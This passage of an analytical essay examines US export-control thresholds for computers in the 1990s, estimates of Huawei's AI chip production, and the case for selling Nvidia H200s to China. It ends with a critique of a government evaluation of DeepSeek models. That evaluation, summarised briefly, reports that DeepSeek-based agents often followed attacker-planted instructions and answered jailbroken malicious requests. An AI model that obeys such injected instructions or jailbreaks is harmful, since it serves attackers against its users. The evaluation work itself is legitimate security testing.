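The third premise set a lower bound for the threshold, which was the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer or of the fastest one that countries of concern already had, whichever was higher. To judge controllability, the study considered a computer's size, age, ease of upgrading, entry-level price, number of units sold and sales channels. It assumed that a popular model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. The resulting lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, rising to 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

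The upper bound came from the first premise. The authors asked American engineers for the smallest computer that could do each military job, then looked up its CTP. A threshold above that figure would let foreign buyers obtain a machine capable of that job without a licence. Among the applications whose requirements were still above the lower bound, one group began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000.

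In 1995, a sensible threshold therefore lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. If the lower bound ever rose above the needs of every important application, no threshold would make sense.

By then, export controls could not deny other countries the computing power needed for many applications. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, and its senior computing scientists estimated that a 0.8-MTOPS machine would have been just enough. Designing the more demanding F-22 fighter took a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. Countries that could not build these aircraft were held back more by a lack of other things, such as advanced materials, than by a lack of computers.

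### One machine and one application

Silicon Graphics' Challenge series was among the most powerful computers that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable in 1995. The company had installed several thousand, many sold through dealers. In 1994, a related model, the PowerChallenge, cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A customer could buy a small version below the export threshold, then add processor boards without the manufacturer's help. Silicon Graphics was confident it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it could not know how many processors each contained.

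The US Navy was developing an infrared system that would let ships detect fast, low-flying cruise missiles. Its developers were writing the software on an Intel computer rated at 8,980 MTOPS. They expected the finished system to need about 13,000, though 7,400 might be just enough.

On these figures, a threshold of 7,000 would have kept computers suitable for the system under export controls in 1995 and 1996. In 1997, uncontrollable machines would reach 7,600, exceeding the system's minimum. A threshold of 10,000 would have immediately freed computers powerful enough for the system from those controls, including a machine like the one the American developers were using.

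The date is uncertain because 7,600 is less than 3% above 7,400 and, according to the study, better software could make up for CTP differences of tens of percent. The study also raised the possibility that some models would become uncontrollable after only one year, which would move the date up to 1996. On the other hand, a naval computer has to fit on a ship, so an office machine with a high enough CTP might still have been unsuitable.

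### The 1996 decision

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. It divided the world into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for civilian ones |
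| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Almost always, with a near-total embargo |

The limits of 7,000 and 10,000 reflect the study's influence, since they match its two groups of applications. The limit of 2,000 is harder to explain because it is less than half the level described as controllable in the study. Officials could neither explain that choice to GAO nor produce any documents about it. One possible defence is that a licence rule still stops law-abiding exporters from selling directly to a weapons laboratory, even if the laboratory could get the computer another way.

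Licences for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian customer was civilian, often without the intelligence needed to tell. From January 1996 to September 1997, they shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

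### The audit

Senator Thad Cochran had asked GAO to examine the analysis behind the decision and, as he put it at a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, to judge the soundness of the policy.

GAO found that the study gave no empirical evidence for its claim that computers below certain speeds were uncontrollable. The study assumed that some machines leaked to countries of concern but did not estimate how many, or what it would cost to prevent the leaks. Its criteria were also vague. For example, its threshold for when tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand units.

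This criticism is largely fair. The study gave good reasons to expect leaks but did not measure them. When GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer, they had none. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because officials rarely looked. American embassies had checked only 20 exported computers in three years, and China had not allowed such checks at all.

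GAO's other main finding was that the study described only American military uses of powerful computers in any detail, although the commissioning departments had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with them. A companion report published the same day, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that government officials had identified how particular countries might use such computers, and at what speeds, only for nuclear weapons.

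The decision did not draw on even the nuclear information, some of which scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories already had. The department finished a formal study in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules changed. It concluded that powerful computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

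An earlier threat assessment might not have changed the threshold much. If the Stanford group was right, nobody could keep computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS from India or Pakistan anyway. The assessment would have mattered more for machines between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS, which the government released to civilian buyers even though they were still controllable according to the study.

GAO also did its own study of foreign availability. American companies' subsidiaries dominated overseas sales and had to obey American rules. Of the three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not give figures by country. A German company had made several sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to the American ones. China, India and Russia built their own machines, but these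 were few and of lower quality, and often used American chips. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

### The replies

The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It said computers were widely available regardless of who made them, and that computing power was secondary for many military applications. GAO asked for the research behind the second claim and received nothing beyond the Stanford study. GAO also pointed out that Commerce had told Congress in March 1998 that controls should be set above the level of foreign availability.

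Commerce's point was reasonable, because a buyer does not care whether a diverted computer is American or Japanese, but the point depended on evidence of diversion, which nobody had collected. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which broadly accepted the audit, added that the United States had helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

The Defense Department said it had considered the security risks and that the study was only one of many inputs. GAO reviewed the four sources that officials named and found that the Stanford study was the only one they cited consistently. The catalogue entry for *Building on the Basics* at Georgia Tech, where Goodman later taught, gives the study a larger role than Defense did, describing it as "much of the basis" for the policy change.

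Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect enough data on other countries' military computing for his group to assess it. His group had already reported this in its study and recommended better data. The study included a general table of several countries' abilities, but the group left the real judgement to "foreign policymakers and the intelligence community".

### A narrow study and a wide decision

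The Stanford group offered a sound method for finding a range of defensible thresholds, provided that its estimates of controllability were right and that the countries concerned posed a threat. The group partly tested the first condition and assumed the second. The government then used the study to justify rules for almost every country, including a 2,000-MTOPS limit that the study did not support.

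Even if officials had read the study's caveats, someone would still have had to assess the threat. The Defense official responsible for counterproliferation policy, whose office had co-sponsored the study, later said the department did no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. The researchers had expected officials to judge the threat, but officials cited the researchers' work instead. Before making a decision based on a narrow study, the body that commissioned it needs to name who will answer the remaining questions.

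### Later increases and a new metric

In 1998, Commerce and Defense released a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer 1998). It examined whether the three premises still held and which thresholds would satisfy them. It also discussed a licensing change under which officials could judge each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, instead of its speed when sold. GAO observed that this would make some "uncontrollable" machines controllable again, so controllability depended partly on the licensing rules.

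GAO kept objecting as the government raised the thresholds further. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that officials had not fully met the reporting requirements Congress had set for such changes. The Clinton administration relaxed the rules again on January 10, 2001, ten days before it left office. According to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*, GAO's Susan Westin told the Senate that this decision did not address all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new thresholds or assess their effect on national security.

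A year later, the Bush administration raised the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for "more thorough analysis" to justify the increase. The new limit was 27 times the 7,000 MTOPS allowed for civilian buyers in 1996, so the threshold had doubled about every 15 months.

In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP) with adjusted peak performance. The new formula counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, the type in traditional Cray supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others, then adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or a trillion weighted operations per second. The limit for countries such as China became 0.75 weighted teraflops, equal to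 2.5 trillion operations per second on non-vector processors or about 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

The formula gives vector processors three times the weight of other processors because they achieve more of their peak speed on difficult scientific problems. In the weather experiment, the Cray did about five times as much work per rated MTOPS as the workstations, so this weighting would have corrected much of the error. For codebreaking, where the workstations lost little of their speed, it would have made the rating less accurate. The formula also measures little of what AI chips do, because they work mostly on numbers much shorter than 64 bits, although officials now argue about foreign availability for those chips too.

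## Counting a rival country's chips

An official deciding whether China may buy an American AI chip has to estimate what China could obtain without it. This foreign availability depends on how many chips a country can get as well as how fast each one is. Most of the debate over these estimates concerns Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series.

### Rating a single chip

American export rules rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can use several lengths, the highest result counts.

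Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the same as the older H100, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Without the bit length in the formula, a chip's rating would double if it were calculated from the 8-bit speed.

Epoch AI notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the usual figure is 800 trillion. The chip's TPP is therefore 12,480 to 12,800, about 80% of the H200's.

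| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | 16 | 5,120 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 16 | 12,480–12,800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than its 2025 chip, the 910C. Nvidia's B300 has just over four times the TPP of the 910C and almost seven times that of the 950, which helps explain why estimates of Nvidia's lead differ.

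Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed by an H100's. A 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5.

TPP does not measure memory. A chip running a model that answers users' questions must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and it sits idle if they arrive slowly. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and moves data faster, but the two have the same TPP. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), the Trump administration privately told chip companies in April 2025 that its controls also covered chips with a memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes a second. The administration did not change the published rules.

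Huawei looks better on bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. At that price, it would match the bandwidth per dollar of a B300 at $40,000.

The rating also leaves out the links between chips, the software that runs them and how often they fail. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, whereas TPP would predict 80%. On that evidence, a count based on TPP overstates the 910C's practical value by about a third.

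### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's dies inside China. An analyst can estimate a year's output of the 910C in five steps:

1. Estimate how many advanced wafers SMIC makes and what share goes to Ascend chips.
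2. Multiply by the number of dies on a wafer. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.
3. Multiply by the yield, which is the fraction of dies that work.
4. Divide by two, because each 910C joins two dies, and multiply by the fraction of chips that survive packaging.
5. Check the result against the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. Each 910C needs eight stacks.

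Even the first step, estimating how many advanced wafers China makes, is disputed. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, a figure they called conservative. A Wall Street Journal report put China's total advanced output that year at about 30,000 wafers a month.

The numbers below are invented, apart from the 80 dies per wafer, but they are of a realistic size.

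| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year for the 910C | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chips that survive packaging | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **Chips that the dies allow** | 336,000 | 768,000 | 1,440,000 |
| HBM stacks | 4 million | 6 million | 8 million |
| **Chips that the memory allows** | 350,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
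| **Finished chips** | 336,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |

Each input varies by at most a third from its middle value, but the high estimate of how many chips the dies allow is more than four times the low one. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and a more realistic range is about 440,000 to 1.1 million. The memory limit matters just as much, because in the middle column Huawei could double its wafers and still not finish any more chips.

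Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that makes 137-square-millimetre phone chips with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 910C dies would work, compared with 35% of the Ascend 950's roughly 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer would then hold about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies. Both chips use two dies, so a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much total computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, although each 950 is weaker.

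The Council on Foreign Relations suggested the 950's lower rating could mean Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips at home. That may be true, but a company that wants the most computing power from a limited number of wafers could sensibly choose the weaker chip.

### Stockpiles

Huawei could supplement each year's production with stockpiled parts. It violated export controls by using a shell company to obtain about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on memory took effect. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung alone shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date.

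Analysts estimate Huawei's remaining stockpile by subtracting what it has used from what it bought, so a small error in either figure can cause a large error in the result. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei's production to the end of 2025 used about 7.6 million, including losses in packaging, leaving 2.8 million, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder would be enough for only 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stacks, and for 410,000 if it received 90%.

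### From output to compute stock

A country's compute stock also includes chips it has bought, smuggled or rented. Unit counts of legal imports can be misleading. Analysts estimate that in 2024 Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), these equal only about 150,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The range spans 1.3 million, more than the roughly 710,000 that Epoch estimates Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025, so even an exact count of Huawei's output would leave China's total very uncertain.

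American controls let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. Whether to count these chips depends on the purpose of the estimate, because China can use them to train models but could lose access to them in a crisis. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

That is 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise it to about 8%. Any of these three percentages could appear in a briefing as "China's share of AI compute".

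### Evidence from data centres and customs

Analysts can also look for the data centres that house the chips. Satellite images show when the buildings go up and how much cooling equipment and how many transformers stand beside them. An analyst uses these details to estimate the site's power capacity, then divides it by the power each chip needs. If a chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, a 100-megawatt site could power 50,000 to 71,000 chips. The images do not show whether the racks are full or whose chips are in them.

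Epoch AI checked this kind of estimate against a company's own figure. Its model of Amazon's data centres implied roughly two million Trainium2 chips, while Amazon had disclosed 1.4 million. The error would probably be larger in China, where companies disclose less. SemiAnalysis has argued that China is short of chips but not of electricity. If so, its data centres may have much more power than their chips can use, and an estimate based on power gives only an upper limit on the number of chips.

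Customs records can expose smuggling when two countries report the same trade differently. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $35,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 in a server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100s, a seventh of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries classify goods.

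Another method begins with how much AI China uses. ChinaTalk estimates the computation needed for that use and divides it by the share of China's chips working at any moment, which it puts at 10 to 30%, with 20% as the central estimate. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a central total of nearly four million. The total would double if the share were 10%. The result is compatible with the supply-side estimate, as expected with ranges this wide.

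### Two official estimates of Huawei's output

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, appeared before a House subcommittee to discuss the bureau's budget and "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes his assessment that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

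The estimate changed as others repeated it. Kessler had spoken of Huawei's capacity, and Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that the company would be able to make just 200,000 chips. By December, the Council on Foreign Relations was describing the estimate as a Commerce Department claim that China would make 200,000 AI chips.

The department does not seem to have published its method. Epoch AI suggests that the figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would exclude any that used TSMC dies or Korean memory. Kessler's word "capacity" fits this reading. But a legislator who wanted to know how many chips Huawei could deliver needed a figure that included the stockpile, which was already public knowledge. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* had reported two months earlier that TSMC's dies were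 enough for 800,000 910Bs and more than a million 910Cs.

The second estimate came out when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) attributed its account of the decision to one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, American officials had concluded that Huawei "would be capable in 2026 of producing a few million" 910Cs. In September, Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 (republished in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

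On December 12, 2025, four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed the estimate in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by January 15 on the evidence behind the decision. No analysis supporting "a few million" appears to be public.

The two estimates are for different years, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but Huawei's capacity would have had to grow at least tenfold in a year for both to be right. Both may be calculated correctly but describe capacity at different steps of production, though this is a guess. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies China could make. An official who looked only at dies could easily arrive at a few million, and one who counted only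 wholly Chinese chips could arrive at 200,000 or fewer.

### What independent analysts expected

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They expected output to fall in 2026 because foreign high-bandwidth memory would run out and Chinese manufacturers could make only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

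The Council on Foreign Relations used two scenarios for Huawei's production in 2025, a median of 400,000 chips and a high of 800,000. It described the high scenario as double the highest public estimates, although it roughly matched SemiAnalysis' central estimate from three months earlier. The Council attributed to SemiAnalysis a 2025 figure of 200,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. The Council's conclusion still holds, because even in its high scenario Huawei made only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

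Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000. It agrees with SemiAnalysis largely because Epoch relied on SemiAnalysis for the 910C, so the two estimates are not independent. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 700,000.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 (capacity) | |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg in September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs |
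| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese memory alone |
| US officials, reported by Bloomberg in December 2025 | | "A few million" 910Cs |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 or 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million, including 430,000 910Cs |

### What the 2026 evidence shows

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025. *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, a Chinese-language summary of the report by 世界新聞網, attributed the numbers to people familiar with the matter.

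Huawei's revenue is a useful check on how many chips it sold because it does not depend on an estimate of yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* put Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, it received $37,500 for each, more than Nvidia charged for an H100. If it sold 800,000, it received about $9,400 for each, close to the $8,500 that its Chinese competitor Cambricon received for a weaker chip. The revenue may include some servers, so the exact number remains uncertain, but 200,000 is unlikely.

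Kessler's figure was therefore too low by a factor of about four as a forecast of Huawei's total production, but it may have been right, or even too high, as a count of wholly Chinese chips. The firm TechInsights took apart a 910C and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The December estimate looks too high. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs in 2026, so even if "a few million" meant only two million, officials overestimated by a factor of almost five. Including the Ascend 950s brings Huawei's expected total to 1.5 million chips, with the combined computing power of 1.1 million 910Cs. The year is not over, and Epoch's forecast relies partly on Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 of one version of the 950. If Huawei ships fewer, the December estimate would look even further off.

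In their forecast, Patel and colleagues also overlooked a use for slower, non-HBM memory, which they dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei's 950PR, in mass production by early 2026, apparently uses such memory. Huawei designed the chip for the least bandwidth-dependent stage of answering a question, and it makes up half of the company's expected output in 2026.

### The case for selling the H200

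Trump announced the decision on December 8, 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), the government would take a 25% surcharge and Nvidia could sell only to approved customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed under the ban. The administration's reasoning, as officials and press reports described it, was roughly this:

1. Huawei already sells systems that perform as well as Nvidia's.
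2. It will soon make them in large numbers.
3. H200 sales would therefore add little to what China can do.
4. American chips would take business from Huawei and keep Chinese developers using American software.

The first premise is true of a particular pair of products. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72, but, as Moolenaar pointed out, it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. The administration could reply that customers buy systems and that China has plenty of electricity to run the extra chips. But this design uses up Huawei's limited chip supply faster. All the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 would be enough for only about 1,700 CloudMatrix systems.

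People with no reason to belittle Huawei agree with the second premise, that it cannot make enough chips. Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, said in autumn 2026 that demand within China exceeded what it could supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. DeepSeek's founder told investors that insufficient production would be the main constraint on Chinese chips until 2028.

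The third premise would not follow even if the second were true. Three million 910Cs have the computing power of about 2.4 million H200s. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, which would more than double that supply. If Huawei instead produces 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch estimates, the same sales would more than quadruple the supply. The three million figure is an assumption, but every 100,000 H200s sold would add computing power equal to about 11% of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

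In the 1990s, the legal test of foreign availability required a comparable product in sufficient quantity. Huawei's CloudMatrix is arguably comparable, but the company does not make enough units. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told a House hearing in January 2026 that sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

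The fourth premise is the administration's best argument because it does not depend on Huawei's current output. A ban pushes Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, and Huawei learns what to fix from their complaints. Epoch AI thinks export controls have held Huawei back but accepts that this feedback could improve Huawei's software. TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* lists American jobs and influence over China's software among the benefits of the sales.

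The policy depends on China being willing to buy the chips. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the policy, said that China was rejecting them and that he was no longer sure the plan would work (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese regulators had privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive put its share of the Chinese market at zero. In July, a House hearing brought the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1.

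Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so it may not lose many sales even if Chinese companies buy H200s. At least for now, most imported chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's Ascend chips. The administration would need to show that the long-term effect on software is worth the immediate increase in computing power, which it could not do with even an accurate count of Huawei's chips.

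### DeepSeek's chips

Officials have also made claims about a single company's chips. Moolenaar told Lutnick in his letter that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips" to train its models. The letter gives no number of chips. The committee was repeating a report in The Information, a technology publication, which the letter cites through a Bloomberg article.

The claim is plausible because DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues also wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to answer most users' requests. But using Nvidia chips does not prove smuggling, since Chinese companies bought many of them legally and could rent others.

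DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, do not settle the matter either. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and that its engineers optimised V4 for them. But the article mainly described using V4 to answer users' questions, and a company can train a model on Nvidia chips and then serve it on Huawei's. The article also said V4 had up to one trillion parameters, while DeepSeek gives 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro, so its other technical details deserve some caution.

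Training compute reveals little about how many chips DeepSeek has. V4 Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 4,700 H100s could complete in 60 days at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek must have had access to roughly that much computing power, or to less for a longer time. But it could own ten times as many chips and produce the same model while using the rest to run experiments and serve customers.

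## The incentives of the bodies that commission and carry out evaluations

The two official estimates of Huawei's chip output each suited the policy at the time. The low one suggested that export controls were working, and the high one, which emerged with the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, suggested that the controls no longer achieved much. Nobody has shown that an official invented either number, but an office can support its own case by choosing what to count.

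The worry applies to tests of AI models as well as to chips:

1. Every evaluation involves choices with no single right answer, such as which question to ask, which models to compare, when to report and what to publish.
2. The commissioning body makes many of these choices, or it appoints and pays the people who do.
3. It often gains more from one conclusion than from another.
4. Therefore, the published conclusion can favour the commissioning body even if every number in it is correct.

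The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that this can happen. Whether it does, and how much it matters, depends on the cases.

### DeepSeek and "American AI dominates"

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement included a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

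The table gives percentage scores for three of the American models and for V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. CAISI published these scores in December 2025 with its results for Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
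| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |
| Mean | 68.2 | 81.3 | 72.8 | 65.5 |

Lutnick's "far behind" is accurate for cyber, where V3.1 trailed the best American model by at least 30 points on both tests, but it poorly describes the knowledge and science results, where the gap was between 1 and 8 points. The size of the gap depends just as much on which American model is used for comparison. On average, V3.1 was 13 points behind GPT-5, between 4 and 5 behind Opus 4, and almost 3 ahead of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

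NIST's announcement compared the best DeepSeek model with the best American one, which is reasonable for judging who leads. A company looking for a free model to run on its own servers would care more about the comparison with gpt-oss, which DeepSeek's V3.1 beat on six of the eight tests.

The evidence on security is stronger. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. With a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are a good reason not to give a DeepSeek agent access to a company's email. The factor of 12 is harder to interpret because the announcement does not give the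 underlying rates, which could be 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its tests therefore excluded any filters that DeepSeek adds to its service. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that tests through a developer's service could give different results, especially on security. It left the American companies' filters on for that report's security tests. This comparison is the right one for someone deciding whether to download an open model, but it is less useful for judging which company takes more care.

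Lutnick's statement about "foreign AI" goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company. One critic, Hartford, adds in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contains no evidence of malicious code or backdoors in DeepSeek's models. That does limit what the report proves about DeepSeek's intentions, but it doesn't refute the security finding, because a model that obeys attackers is a problem whether or not its developer meant it to.

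The announcement also stated that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The evidence was a comparison with a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. It cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. A comparison with one model does not show that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American models in general.

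The trade publication MeriTalk then attributed Lutnick's phrase to CAISI in its headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

Congress had heard a very different account five months earlier, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The report called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and opened with an unnamed American executive's claim that the American lead was closer to three months than to 18. A small lead helps justify the tighter controls on China that the committee wanted, while the Commerce Department promotes American products, which are easier to sell if the lead is large. Both thought people should avoid DeepSeek and disagreed only about how good its models were.

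### The question and the date

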